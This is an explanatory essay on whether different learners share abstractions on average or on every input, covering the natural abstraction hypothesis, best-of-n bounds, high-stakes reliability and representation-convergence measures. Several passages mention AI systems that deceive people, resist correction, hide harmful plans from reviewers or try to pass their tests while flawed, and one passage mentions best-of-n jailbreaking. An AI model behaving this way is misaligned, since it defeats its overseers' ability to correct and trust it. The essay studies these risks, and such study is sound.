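# Average-case and worst-case agreement between the abstractions of different learners

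## What it means for learners to share an abstraction, on average and always

People, animals and artificial neural networks all build models of their surroundings from data, and these models often group things in similar ways. A child and an image classifier, for example, both learn to treat apples as one kind of thing. How far learners agree depends on the standard used. Average-case agreement means that they apply a concept in the same way to the inputs they usually encounter. Worst-case agreement means that they do so for every input in some set, including any chosen to expose differences between them. Two learners can agree almost perfectly on average and still fail the worst-case standard.

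### Learners, abstractions and an apple

A learner is any system that builds a model of its surroundings from data, such as a person, a crow or a neural network. An apple consists of something like 10^25 atoms, and no learner tracks them. A learner can predict whether the apple will roll off the table or taste sweet by knowing only that it is an apple, how big it is, where it lies and how ripe it is. An abstraction is a summary like this, which keeps the information useful for prediction and drops the rest. Laurence and Margolis (2012) trace the notion back at least as far as John Locke, who took abstraction to be the source of all general ideas.

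A latent variable is an unobserved quantity that a model infers from its observations and uses to explain why they tend to change together. For example, a model can infer a fruit's ripeness from its colour, smell and softness. A neural network encodes this information as numbers, and the numbers that encode a given input are the network's representation of that input. Two networks may both have the abstraction "apple" but encode it with quite different numbers.

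Two systems can also behave identically and have nothing recognisable in common inside. John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend), gave an extreme example in a 2022 interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*. A system could encrypt all its inputs and decrypt all its outputs, so that it behaves optimally while its interior looks like noise. Agreement in verdicts is therefore weaker than agreement in representations, but it is much easier to measure. The disagreement rate of two learners is the probability, under a stated input distribution (the probability of each input), that one applies the concept and the other does not.

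In the interview, Wentworth argues that we should expect different learners to agree because babies can learn the word "apple" from one or two examples. There are 2^1,000,000 possible pictures of a million bits. (Wentworth says a megabyte, which is eight times as large, but the argument is the same.) A classifier for "apple" must assign yes or no to each picture, so there are 2 raised to the power 2^1,000,000 possible classifiers. Each labelled example rules out at most half of the remaining candidates, so a baby who began with all of them would need 2^1,000,000 examples. Since one or two are enough, the baby must begin with a very short list. An adult who uses the word must be working from much the same list, or the two would never understand each other.

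This shows that humans share strong expectations about what a word might stand for. It is weaker evidence about other learners, because those expectations may come from the basic brain structure and evolutionary history that humans share. It also covers very few of the 2^1,000,000 possible pictures, almost all of which are static that no one has ever looked at. A baby and an adult check their agreement on apples, pears and tennis balls, but they could differ on any number of pictures that neither will ever see.

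### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Wentworth thinks that the world itself, more than any likeness between learners, accounts for shared concepts. Wentworth (2021), in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, splits this idea into three claims:

- *Abstractability.* For most physical systems, the information that matters far away from the system fits into a summary much smaller than the system itself.
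- *Human-compatibility.* These summaries are the abstractions that people use in everyday thought and language.
- *Convergence.* A wide variety of cognitive architectures, meaning kinds of learner, learn and use approximately the same summaries.

A box of bouncing balls illustrates abstractability. Each collision magnifies an observer's uncertainty about the balls' positions and speeds, until the observer can predict only what follows from the total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box. Those three quantities stay fixed, and they are the ones that appear in the ideal gas law. Similarly, a gear contains an enormous number of atoms, but predicting the rest of the gearbox takes only one number, the gear's angle of rotation. Wentworth also points to the history of science. Billions of things might conceivably affect the speed of a sled, but an experimenter has to control perhaps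 a dozen.

The three claims call for different kinds of evidence. Wentworth treats abstractability and human-compatibility as empirical, and proposes to test them by simulating a realistic system in detail, computing what information reaches its distant parts, and checking whether that information is compact and whether a person would recognise it. He treats convergence as more mathematical, something to prove, although experiments would have to show which theorems are worth trying to prove. The experiment for convergence is to train learners in a simulated world whose abstractions the experimenter already knows, and then look for those abstractions inside the learners.

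One can accept that a world offers compact summaries and still doubt that every learner uses them. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth described what he calls the telephone theorem. Where things interact only with their neighbours, information survives over a long distance only if each step passes it on almost perfectly. The theorem is about worlds and does not involve learners. When the interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked how many agents were supposed to converge and which class of agents he had in mind, Wentworth replied that the mathematics did not yet address the question.

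The usual wording of the convergence claim also leaves open whether learners must agree on average or on every input. The 2021 text uses the phrases "most physical systems", "a wide variety" of architectures and "approximately" the same summaries. Wentworth, in a set of slides, uses "most human concepts" and "a wide range" of architectures. These phrases do not specify which learners must agree or how closely, and the claim does not mention inputs at all. "Approximately the same" might mean that two learners' concepts differ slightly everywhere, or that they coincide almost everywhere and differ completely in a few places, which for many purposes is a very different situation.

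Filan raised whales as a possible problem for the hypothesis, since people once counted them as fish and biologists now do not. Wentworth answered that a word picks out a cluster of similar things, and that people can agree on the cluster's centre and the main ways its members vary without agreeing on a sharp boundary. He added that human concepts need not always match the natural ones. This is a reasonable account of how words work, but it implies that two learners can share the abstraction "fish", in his sense, and still disagree about whether a whale is a fish.

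The critical essay *Abstractions are not Natural* challenges the other loose phrase, the "wide variety" of learners. It considers pairs of learners that differ in one respect and asks whether a defender of the hypothesis would accept the resulting difference in their concepts as a refutation. If one learner has a colour camera and the other a black-and-white one, only the first will form the concept "blue". In a game on a grid of six by six pixels, a program with plenty of memory can store a separate rule for each of the 36 pixels, whereas a program under pressure to be short will group them into "top half" and "bottom half". A program rewarded for the colour of the outer rim will instead form the concepts "rim" and "middle". If the defender excludes every such case by requiring the same senses, surroundings, constraints and goals, the hypothesis comes close to claiming only that identical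 learners learn the same things.

In a reply to *Abstractions are not Natural*, Wentworth requires only that learners share an environment. He argues that learners with different senses should still converge as they become more capable. Humans, for example, cannot see infrared or radio waves but still came to find both concepts useful. If learners with different goals or constraints failed to converge, he would count that against the hypothesis, provided that the goals and constraints reward general-purpose ability and the learners actually attain it. A system could do without the natural abstractions, but it would need vastly more computation or data, so he expects "basically-all highly capable systems" to use them.

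This version is much more precise than the original wording because it names a class of learners. It still needs a test of capability that doesn't depend on the learner's concepts. Otherwise anyone can dismiss a learner with odd concepts as not capable enough, and no evidence could count against the claim. The argument that learners lose something by having flawed concepts is also limited. A learner whose concept of an apple goes wrong on one picture in a billion loses almost nothing, so there is hardly any pressure to remove the flaw. The argument gives a reason to expect agreement on most of what capable systems encounter, but only a weak reason to expect it on the rest.

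### Typical or every

Anyone who claims convergence must make two choices, one about learners and one about inputs. Suppose various classifiers label pictures from a camera above a supermarket's tills as "apple" or "not apple".

| | Typical inputs | Every input |
|---|---|---|
| **Typical learners** | Most classifiers trained on till pictures agree about most of the pictures from an ordinary day. | Most classifiers trained on till pictures agree about every picture that the camera could take. |
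| **Every learner** | Any two classifiers that pass the shop's accuracy test agree about most of the pictures from an ordinary day. | Any two classifiers that pass the shop's accuracy test agree about every picture that the camera could take. |

Average-case convergence belongs in the top left cell. People use "worst case" for any of the other three cells, so anyone claiming worst-case convergence has to specify whether the claim covers all inputs, all learners or both.

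"Typical" has a definite meaning only relative to a distribution, whether it describes inputs or learners. An ordinary day at the till brings Galas and Braeburns, few quinces and no wax fruit, so a rate of agreement measured there does not carry over to a shop that sells table decorations. A "typical classifier" might be one of many training runs of a single design that differ only in their random starting numbers, or a product picked at random from the market. Ten runs of one design can agree closely and still reveal little about how well products on the market agree.

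A claim about every learner must specify which class of learners it covers. If the class contains every function from pictures to yes or no, the claim is false, because for each classifier there is another that gives the opposite answer on every picture. The claim is true but useless if the class contains only copies of one classifier. A useful class lies somewhere in between, and its definition should let an outsider decide whether a given system belongs to it.

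In symbols, let A and B be learners, let x be an input, and let P be an input distribution. The disagreement rate is

d(A, B) = the probability, when x comes from P, that A(x) ≠ B(x).

An average-case claim is that d(A, B) stays below some tolerance ε for most pairs of learners drawn from a distribution Q. Anyone making this claim must specify P, Q, ε and what "most" means. A claim that is worst-case over both inputs and learners is that A(x) = B(x) for every x in a set S and every A and B in a class C, so S and C must be specified.

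Claims about every learner are sometimes easy to prove. Suppose that the shop's test guarantees an error rate of at most 1 per cent on an ordinary day's pictures. Two classifiers can disagree about a picture only if at least one of them is wrong, so any two that pass the test disagree on at most 2 per cent of the day's pictures, whatever their design. This proves the claim in the bottom left cell. No similar argument from error rates can prove the claims in the right-hand column, which require agreement on every picture, because even two classifiers with an error rate of one in a billion could differ on some picture.

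### One string in a million

A smaller example shows the exact gap between average-case and worst-case agreement. Learners A and B each sort the 1,048,576 (2^20) strings of 20 bits into two classes, and they agree on all but one string.

If every string is equally likely, the disagreement rate is 1 in 1,048,576. A tester who draws 10,000 strings at random has a 99 per cent chance of finding no disagreement. Even with 1,048,576 random draws, as many as there are strings, the tester has about a 37 per cent chance of missing the one string on which the learners disagree, because some strings are drawn more than once.

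If someone can choose the string and knows where A and B differ, they can always produce a disagreement. If they don't know, they can try the strings one by one, which takes about half a million attempts on average and 1,048,576 at most. At a thousand strings a second, the whole search takes under 18 minutes. The learners have not changed, only how the strings are chosen.

A and B can also disagree often without an adversary choosing the strings. Suppose the exceptional string is the one with 20 zeros, and the strings come from a sensor that sends 20 zeros whenever it is idle. If the sensor is idle half of the time, A and B disagree at least half of the time. The disagreement rate depends on the distribution of strings as well as on the two learners, so it can go from negligible to large even if the learners don't change.

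Every 20-bit input can be checked, but each further bit doubles the work, so an exhaustive check is infeasible for pictures of a million bits. A clever search can still succeed where a blind one could not. For example, people have found adversarial images, which are pictures altered, often imperceptibly, until a classifier gets them wrong.

### Testing the two readings

The published wording of the natural abstraction hypothesis fits both the average-case and the worst-case reading, and researchers rely on both. The survey *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists "Average Case" as the target of steering, a technique that alters a language model's internal numbers while it runs. It also lists, among the technique's assumptions, that the model learns a "fundamentally humanish ontology", roughly a human-like stock of concepts. The survey's entry *Natural abstractions* lists "Worst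 Case" as the target of that research programme. Both programmes draw on the idea that machines and people share concepts, but the natural abstractions programme needs them to share concepts more reliably.

In practice, the two readings differ in how evidence bears on them. One can test an average-case claim by sampling learners and inputs and counting the disagreements. The estimate improves as the sample grows, and a single odd case has little effect on it. It holds only for the distributions sampled and has to be made again when they change.

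Unlike an average-case claim, a worst-case claim is refuted by a single confirmed disagreement within the stated set and class, however many agreements came before it. Agreements confirm the claim only if they cover every case, so establishing it takes a proof or, where the set is small enough, an exhaustive check.

Much of the disagreement over the hypothesis looks milder once average-case and worst-case claims are separated. *Abstractions are not Natural* challenges readers to name any abstraction and promises to construct a system that lacks it. If this can be done, the claim about every learner is false. That would not affect the claim about typical learners, and it would refute the claim about every highly capable learner only if the constructed system were itself highly capable. Wentworth's remark that human concepts need not always match the natural ones is likewise compatible with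 an average-case claim about human concepts, but would rule out a worst-case claim about all of them.

The main attempts to prove agreement for a whole class of learners concern natural latents, which are latent variables that make parts of the data independent of one another and that a learner can work out from any one of those parts. Any such theorem covers only the learners and data that satisfy its assumptions. Anyone applying it to a particular network first has to check whether the assumptions hold there, and if they check by sampling, the worst-case conclusion rests on an average-case measurement.

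## Working out how much agreement a use requires

How closely two learners need to agree depends on what people will use them for. A classifier that gets one picture in a thousand wrong is accurate enough for a supermarket estimating its weekly apple sales, but not for a hospital kitchen that relies on it to keep apples away from allergic patients. People can work out most of the requirement by answering five questions. It is best to do this before looking at any test results, because a high rate of agreement makes it tempting to lower the requirement to match.

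- Who or what chooses the inputs? Shoppers bring whatever they want to eat, but a thief brings whatever the classifier will mistake for something cheaper. A program that searches for the highest-scoring picture also departs from an ordinary day's pictures, although it has no wish to cheat.
- How many inputs will there be?
- What does one failure cost?
- Can anyone notice a failure and correct the learner before the damage adds up?
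- How did this learner come to be the one in use? Its developer may have trained one classifier and kept it, or trained a hundred and kept whichever did best on the test.

A failure here is an input on which the learner and the person relying on it apply the concept differently in a way that matters for the use. If every disagreement matters, the failure rate equals the disagreement rate.

### Carrying an average over to new inputs

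Let P be the input distribution in testing and Q the one in use. The density ratio of an input is its probability under Q divided by its probability under P. Suppose that this ratio is at most R for every input. The failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all the inputs that cause failures, and moving from P to Q multiplies each term in the sum by at most R. Therefore

failure rate in use ≤ R × failure rate in testing.

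The bound holds whichever inputs cause the failures, so nobody has to identify those inputs. If no picture is more than three times as likely in autumn as it was in the tests, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 in the tests becomes at most 3 in 10,000 in autumn.

R can be large even when the two distributions are much alike. If wax fruit appears in 1 picture in 100,000 at the tested shop and 1 in 100 at another shop, and the shops are otherwise the same, then R is 1,000. A tested rate of 1 in 10,000 then gives a bound of 10 per cent. This is far too pessimistic, since 99 per cent of the second shop's pictures are of kinds that are no more common there than at the tested shop.

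Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, work with an average of the density ratio as well as its maximum. If C is the average ratio over the inputs in use, a standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz) gives

failure rate in use ≤ √(C × failure rate in testing).

For the second shop, C is about 11, so the bound falls to 3.3 per cent. Someone who knows that only the wax fruit has become more common can get a tighter bound, because even if the classifier fails on every piece of wax fruit, the total comes to about 1 per cent.

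Neither bound helps with inputs that never occur in testing, because the density ratio for those inputs is infinite. The bounds also don't help against an adversary who knows where the learners differ. In the earlier example, two learners differ on one string out of 1,048,576. An adversary who always sends that string raises R to 1,048,576 and both bounds to 100 per cent.

### Picking the best of n

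Suppose the supermarket wants a picture of an apple for a poster. It draws n pictures at random from the till camera's archive and uses the one that its classifier scores as most apple-like. AI developers do the same with language models, which is called best-of-n sampling. They generate n answers with the model, score them with a reward model, which is a second network that predicts how good each answer is, and use the answer with the highest score.

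For best-of-n, R is n. The chosen picture can be a failure only if at least one of the n candidates is, and the chance of that is at most n times the failure rate of a single random picture. The ratio also follows from an exact formula that Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* for the case where no two candidates have the same score. Let a be the probability that a random candidate scores no higher than x, and b the probability that it scores lower, so that a − b is the probability of x itself. Best-of-n returns x with probability aⁿ − bⁿ. This factors into (a − b) times a sum of n terms, each at most 1, so it is at most n(a − b).

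If the classifier and the shop's manager disagree about 1 picture in 10,000, the best of 100 pictures is a failure at most 1 per cent of the time. For the best of 10,000, the bound is 100 per cent, which is uninformative.

The true rate depends on how the scores relate to the failures. If they are unrelated, the rate stays at 1 in 10,000 for any n. If failures tend to score badly, picking the highest-scoring candidate makes them rarer. The rate is highest when failures score above everything else, because then a failure is picked whenever the candidates include one, which happens just under 1 per cent of the time for n = 100 and 63 per cent for n = 10,000. Wax apples could easily score this way, since they are redder, rounder and shinier than most real ones.

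Huang and colleagues observed the effect in language models that answered school mathematics problems from the GSM8K test set. As the number of candidates, N, grew, accuracy first rose and then fell, even though the chosen answers scored highly with the reward model. In their theory, accuracy rises because a larger draw is more likely to include a good answer, and falls because the possible loss from the reward model's mistakes grows in proportion to √N times its typical error on random answers. They also construct cases in which the loss grows at about this rate, and they warn that a user may be unable to tell, for a given question, where the decline begins. Their alternative algorithm limits how strongly it favours high scores, so its performance does not fall below a certain level however many answers it draws.

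People often use the KL divergence, the average log density ratio over the inputs in use, to report how far a selection process departs from random sampling. Many papers gave the KL divergence of best-of-n as exactly log n − (n − 1)/n, but Beirami and colleagues showed that this is only an upper bound. For a model with two equally likely outputs, the true value never exceeds log 2, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

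A small KL divergence doesn't guarantee that failures stay rare. For example, a process might draw a picture at random 99 per cent of the time and otherwise return one particular picture, whose probability in testing was one in a million. Its KL divergence is about 0.08, less than half of the 0.19 that the formula gives for the best of two. If the learners disagree only on that picture, the process raises the failure rate from one in a million to 1 per cent, whereas picking the best of two can at most double it. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) also bounds the Rényi divergences, a family that can give extreme ratios more weight. For the member of the family that considers only the largest ratio, the bound for best-of-n is log n, which again means that R is at most n.

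The same arithmetic applies to attackers. Beirami and colleagues cite work that uses best-of-n for jailbreaking, which means getting a model to give answers it normally refuses to give. If an attacker makes n independent attempts and keeps the most harmful result, R is n, and it can be higher if the attacker learns from each attempt. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the safe case to choosing at random from a large heap with one rotten apple. Quantilizers, agents that choose at random among good-enough actions, keep R small by design, whereas a planner that searches millions of plans for the best one makes R very large.

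### Counting uses and tests

A low failure rate can still make a failure likely if there are many uses. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one failure in 10,000 independent uses is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63 per cent. To get this down to 1 per cent, the rate has to be about one in a million. If the uses are not independent, perhaps because one dirty lens spoils a whole afternoon's pictures, failures tend to come in clusters and the chance of having any is lower. Whether or not the uses are independent, the chance of at least one failure is at most the number of uses times the failure rate.

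Establishing rates this low takes many tests. If the true rate were 0.1 per cent, there would be only about a 5 per cent chance that 3,000 random tests produced no failures. So 3,000 tests without a failure support, at 95 per cent confidence, only the claim that the rate is below about 0.1 per cent. In general, N tests without a failure support a rate below about 3/N. A single failure among the 3,000 raises the limit to about 0.16 per cent. These figures assume that the tests are independent random draws from P and that whoever checks them recognises every failure.

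To combine these rules, suppose that a system will make m choices, each with a density ratio of at most R, and that its owner will accept a probability q of at least one failure. The failure rate in testing then has to be at most q/(mR), and showing this takes about 3mR/q tests without a failure. The table gives the results for q = 1 per cent.

| Choices | How the system picks each input | Highest acceptable rate in testing | Clean tests needed |
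|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | At random | 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 1 | Best of 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | At random | 1 in 1 million | 3 million |
| 10,000 | Best of 100 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million |

A kitchen's staff might complete the tests in the first row in a day, but nobody could complete those in the last row if they had to check each one by hand.

It may be possible to estimate a failure rate without sampling. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is looking for methods that estimate a network's average output from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Its algorithm for one simple type of network does this more efficiently than sampling. However, the algorithm's accuracy is an average over possible settings of the weights, so its estimate could be poor for the particular network that someone wants to use.

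The rule of 3/N also fails if the tests helped to choose the learner. Suppose a developer tests 100 classifiers on 3,000 pictures and keeps one that made no errors. Even if all 100 had a true failure rate of 0.1 per cent, about five of them would make no errors by luck. After allowing for this, the result supports only the claim that the chosen classifier's failure rate is below about 0.25 per cent. If the classifier then passes 3,000 fresh tests without an error, the bound returns to 0.1 per cent.

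### Low stakes and high stakes

Whether a use needs an average-case or a worst-case claim depends mostly on how much harm one failure does and how quickly someone can correct it. In *Low-stakes alignment*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano defines the easier case, a low-stakes situation, as one where people care very little about any small number of decisions, so only the system's average behaviour over a long period matters. That period has to be much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system.

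Under these conditions a change in the input distribution does limited harm. The system may behave badly for a while, but it adapts once its owners retrain it on the new inputs. Let ρ be the most damage a single decision can do, k the number of decisions made before retraining catches up, and T the total number of decisions. Christiano's goal is for the total shortfall, compared with a system that does what people want, to grow no faster than ρk√T.

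Suppose that a mislabelled fruit costs the shop at most £1 and that retraining lags 100 decisions behind. Ignoring a constant factor, the shortfall over a million decisions is £100,000, an average of 10p per decision. Over 100 million decisions, the average falls to 1p. If a single mistake could bankrupt the shop, the formula would give no useful limit on the shortfall.

Christiano acknowledges two gaps in the argument. The mathematical guarantee holds for simple (convex) learning problems, which do not include training neural networks, though he expects something similar to hold for them. It also assumes that someone can score each decision correctly, but in practice people may not know for years which decision was best. For example, a shop cannot retrain on its labelling mistakes if it never finds out which fruits it mislabelled, even if each mistake costs little.

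A situation can be unsafe even when each decision in it has low stakes. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any large change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. AI systems could still do great harm there if people couldn't understand the pieces.

In a high-stakes setting, by contrast, one bad decision can be catastrophic. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) make the same distinction in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*. They write that the aim is good average performance when no single action is catastrophic, and that avoiding worst-case failures becomes important when one could be.

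In *Learning with catastrophes* (2016), Christiano proposed a way to think about such settings. He defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that people are not willing to let it happen even once, such as a self-driving car accelerating to 65 mph in a residential area and hitting a pedestrian. He judges a learner by its probability of causing a catastrophe and by how well it performs otherwise. During training, developers can ask an oracle, which may be a person, whether a given sequence of observations and actions is catastrophic, even if it has never happened, but there is no time to ask once the learner is in use.

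With unlimited questions, the problem is easy in principle. The developers run the learner in every possible environment, add any catastrophe they find to its training data as an example of what to avoid, and repeat until none remain. Because the number of environments grows exponentially, Christiano suggests replacing the exhaustive search with an adversary, a second learner that plays the part of the environment and tries to provoke a catastrophe. If a good adversary can't provoke one, the real world hopefully won't either, but he doubts that this approach can work on its own.

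The scheme still depends on agreement between learners, because the oracle's concept of catastrophe must match what people care about on the strange inputs the adversary finds. Christiano points out that a powerful system might do something catastrophic that looks harmless to a human judge. He therefore wants the judge to be a team of people and AI systems more competent than the learner it judges.

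Ziegler and colleagues tested this on a small scale. As Ziegler explained in AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), a language model continued pieces of fan fiction by one sentence, and a "catastrophe" was a sentence that introduced a new injury. The researchers trained a classifier to detect such sentences, attacked it, and trained it further on the attacks that worked. They report in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* that a cautious threshold made the filter highly reliable while barely lowering the average quality of the stories. The method depends, they note, on the attacks covering the space of catastrophic inputs well enough, so a filter that has survived every attack so far may still fail on a new one.

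### Worst-case reasoning as a research method

Researchers who use worst-case reasoning to look for good ideas may still end up without a worst-case guarantee for any particular system.

Christiano describes his own version in *My research methodology*. He proposes a training method, tries to tell a plausible story in which it produces an AI system that deceives people and resists correction, and rejects the method if he succeeds. In one of his stories, a system models the world in terms of atoms and never forms the concepts people use. It can predict what a camera will record, but nothing in it corresponds to what its owners want to know. On closer examination, Christiano found a contradiction in this story, because a computer cannot simulate in atomic detail a world that contains the computer itself. A milder version, in which the system's concepts are merely alien to people, remained plausible.

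One such story is enough to reject a method, but it isn't evidence that real systems develop this way. Christiano says he doesn't know when, or whether, some of the failures he describes would happen. He uses the approach because thinking of one failure is often faster than finding out how a method behaves in practice, and because a method that survives the search for failures has a good chance of working on future systems that nobody can yet describe. At best, he expects convincing arguments and years of failed attempts to find a flaw, rather than a proof of safety.

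In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris separates several reasons for assuming the worst, which he thinks people often confuse. One reason is that something is working against you. If an AI system is searching for a harmful plan that its human reviewers will miss, it doesn't matter how rare such plans are.

Another reason is that most of the options are bad, so even a random choice will probably go wrong. Shlegeris applies this to training, which isn't aimed at producing a dangerous model, so the risk depends on how common dangerous models are among those it might produce. By the density-ratio bound, if 1 training run in 1,000 gives a learner with a hidden flaw, picking the best-scoring of 20 runs gives a flawed one at most 2 per cent of the time. Once a flawed learner exists and is trying to pass its tests, the first reason applies again, and closing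 only some of the gaps in the tests achieves little.

Cryptographers assume the worst case for a different reason. They design for someone reading every message, although usually nobody does, because a method that works in that case also works when nobody is reading. A reader of *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* adds that the worst case is often much easier to reason about than a realistic one.

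The reason for requiring a given level of agreement affects how to answer the objection that a failure is far-fetched. If an adversary is searching for the failure, its rarity offers no protection. If inputs arrive at random, one needs to measure how rare the failure is. If the requirement is only an assumption made to simplify the research, the objection may be correct without being a reason to change the method.

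### When no system can meet the demand

Many people regard worst-case demands as hopeless. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR.AI, stated that all machine-learning systems of the time were vulnerable to adversarial attack, including superhuman game-playing systems, and that worst-case robustness might continue to lag behind average-case ability. Christiano reports that many people think his task is impossible because any training method must surely fail under some conditions. He gave himself a 25 to 50 per cent chance of finding a method for which he could not tell a plausible story of failure.

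The objection is correct for some demands. *Learning with catastrophes* assumes that some way of acting never leads to a catastrophe, whatever the environment does. A commenter pointed out that this cannot hold if the environment can do anything and the oracle judges only by outcomes, because some environments produce a catastrophe no matter how the learner acts.

The usual reply is to require something weaker than perfection on every conceivable input. Christiano's oracle marks a sequence as catastrophic only if the learner made a terrible decision and its observations were plausible, meaning that people could reasonably expect the learner to cope with them. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018) restricts the inputs more precisely. Researchers had repeatedly proposed defences that later failed against stronger attacks, so the paper looks for defences that hold against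 every attack in a stated class, such as all changes to an image below a certain size.

One can also narrow what must hold in every case. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* adopts Christiano's idea of acceptability: people can be content with a model that always behaves acceptably and does well on average. The hospital kitchen needs its classifier never to pass an apple as safe, and can accept many false alarms in exchange, so the classifier doesn't have to agree with the cook about every quince.

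If agreement is required only on a narrower class of inputs, somebody has to make sure that the inputs stay within that class. *Online Learning 2*, which develops the idea of learning with catastrophes, gives conditions under which a learner can avoid them, but describes those conditions, which include knowing the input distribution, as hard to meet. The kitchen can fix the lighting, bolt down the camera and send every blurred picture to a person, so it can reasonably require agreement only on sharp pictures taken under one lamp. It can't control which varieties of apple the supplier will deliver next year, so a guarantee that covers only this year's varieties would leave its patients at risk.

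## Measuring agreement on ordinary data

Counting how often two learners' verdicts differ requires both to give verdicts on the same concept, and many pairs don't. For example, neither a network trained only on pictures nor one trained only on text can label a photograph "apple". Researchers therefore often compare such networks' representations of ordinary data, such as captioned photographs. Much of the published evidence for convergence comes from these comparisons.

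### From inputs to a score

To compare two networks, a researcher runs a sample of n inputs through both and records the numbers each produces at one layer, which is one stage of the network's calculation. When a vision model is compared with a language model, the vision model gets pictures and the language model gets their captions. Each network then has one list of numbers for each input. Most measures check whether the two networks arrange the inputs in the same way relative to one another. Comparing the lists number by number would be meaningless, because the third number in one network has no particular connection with the third number in the other.

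One such measure is the overlap of nearest neighbours. For each input, the researcher finds the k other inputs whose representations in network A are most similar to its own, does the same for network B, and calculates the fraction of neighbours that the two sets share. The score is the average of this fraction over all inputs.

Suppose the sample is pictures of three real apples, three candles and a wax apple, and k is 2. In both networks, the nearest neighbours of each real apple are the other two real apples, and those of each candle are the other two candles, so these six pictures each score 1. The wax apple's nearest neighbours are two real apples in network A and two candles in network B, so it scores 0. The overall score is 6/7, or 0.86. Neighbours picked at random would give an average score of k/(n − 1), which here is 2/6, or 0.33.

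The overlap score gives every input equal weight, so 0.86 could also come from a slight difference on every picture. The score ignores distances, so the candles could be a hundred times further from the apples in network B without changing it. It also depends on what else is in the sample. Without the wax apple, the two networks would score 1.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses all pairs of inputs at once. For each network, the researcher subtracts the average representation from every input's representation, then computes the inner product of every two inputs, which is large when their representations point the same way. The results fill a table with n rows and n columns. If K and L are the tables for the two networks, then

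CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²),

where each sum runs over all the cells. CKA is 1 if one table is a multiple of the other, and it doesn't change if someone rotates or rescales a network's representations. Cells with large values dominate the sums. One picture among 1,000 accounts for only about 0.2 per cent of the cells, so unless its values are unusually large, the networks can disagree completely about it and CKA will hardly change.

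A researcher can also train a map to predict network B's representation of an input from network A's, then measure the average error on inputs not used to train the map. A flexible map may compute much of B's representation itself instead of reading it from A's. Even if a simple map succeeds, this shows only that the information is present in A, not that A uses it.

None of these scores measures how often learners disagree. Learners with different representations can still reach the same verdicts, so a low score doesn't show that their verdicts differ.

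### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The current claim that representations converge comes largely from Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They argued that vision and language models measure the distance between data points in increasingly similar ways as the models get larger. They suggested that the models are approaching a shared statistical model of reality, an idea they named after Plato's ideal forms. Their best-known test measured neighbour overlap on 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, with k set to 10, and reported the score for the best-matching pair of layers. Language models that did better at language tasks had a higher overlap with vision models.

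The overlap was modest. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev et al., 2026) repeated the test with the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA and found an overlap of 0.135, so the two models typically share one or two of an input's ten nearest neighbours. Chance would give about 0.01, so the models clearly have something in common. But the hypothesis depends more on the trend than on the level, since it predicts that overlap will keep rising as models improve.

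This evidence is average-case for both inputs and learners, because each score is a mean over one sample of pictures and the trend is a correlation across one sample of models. In later studies, researchers questioned whether the trend was partly an artefact of the measures and whether it would hold on other data.

### Correcting for chance

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identified two ways larger models can get higher scores without having more in common.

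CKA depends partly on width, which is how many numbers each representation contains. If two networks produce only independent random noise, their CKA should be close to zero. But every input resembles itself, so the diagonal cells are large in both tables, and this raises CKA. For Gaussian noise with n inputs and width d, CKA is about d/(n + d), which is 0.5 when there are 1,024 inputs and the width is 1,024. The chance level of neighbour overlap is k/(n − 1) at any width.

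Depth can also inflate agreement when a paper reports only the best pair of layers. Two models with 30 layers each have 900 pairs, and the highest of 900 scores will be above the average even if all the differences are luck. Deeper models have more pairs to select from.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions many times so that they no longer match their pictures, and repeat the whole calculation for each shuffle, including the choice of the best pair of layers. They then rescale the results, setting the score that only 5 per cent of the shuffles exceed to 0 and keeping a perfect score at 1.

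They applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between the score and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for CKA, but stayed near 0.85 for neighbour overlap. They concluded that networks are converging on which inputs are neighbours, but found little evidence that the overall arrangement converges. Some trend remains for CKA, though much of the original trend came from the size of the models.

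However, CKA covers the whole sample and depends on distances, whereas neighbour overlap covers only close neighbours and ignores distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two differences with a measure that covers the whole sample but ignores distances. The measure joins all the inputs in each network with the shortest possible set of links, called a minimum spanning tree, and counts the links that the two networks' trees share. After the shuffling correction, this score also rose with model capability. When the shared links also had to have similar lengths, agreement weakened and the trend flattened.

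The stricter settings are very demanding. At the middle one, a 1 per cent difference in length removes almost two thirds of a link's weight. Even so, the result matters for concepts with a threshold. Two networks might both place a Gala closer to a Braeburn than to a pear, but a rule that accepts anything within a certain distance of a typical apple could still classify the same fruit differently in the two networks.

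### Changing the data

The shuffling correction shows whether two networks have anything in common, but not how detailed the common part is. The sample matters a great deal for measuring that detail.

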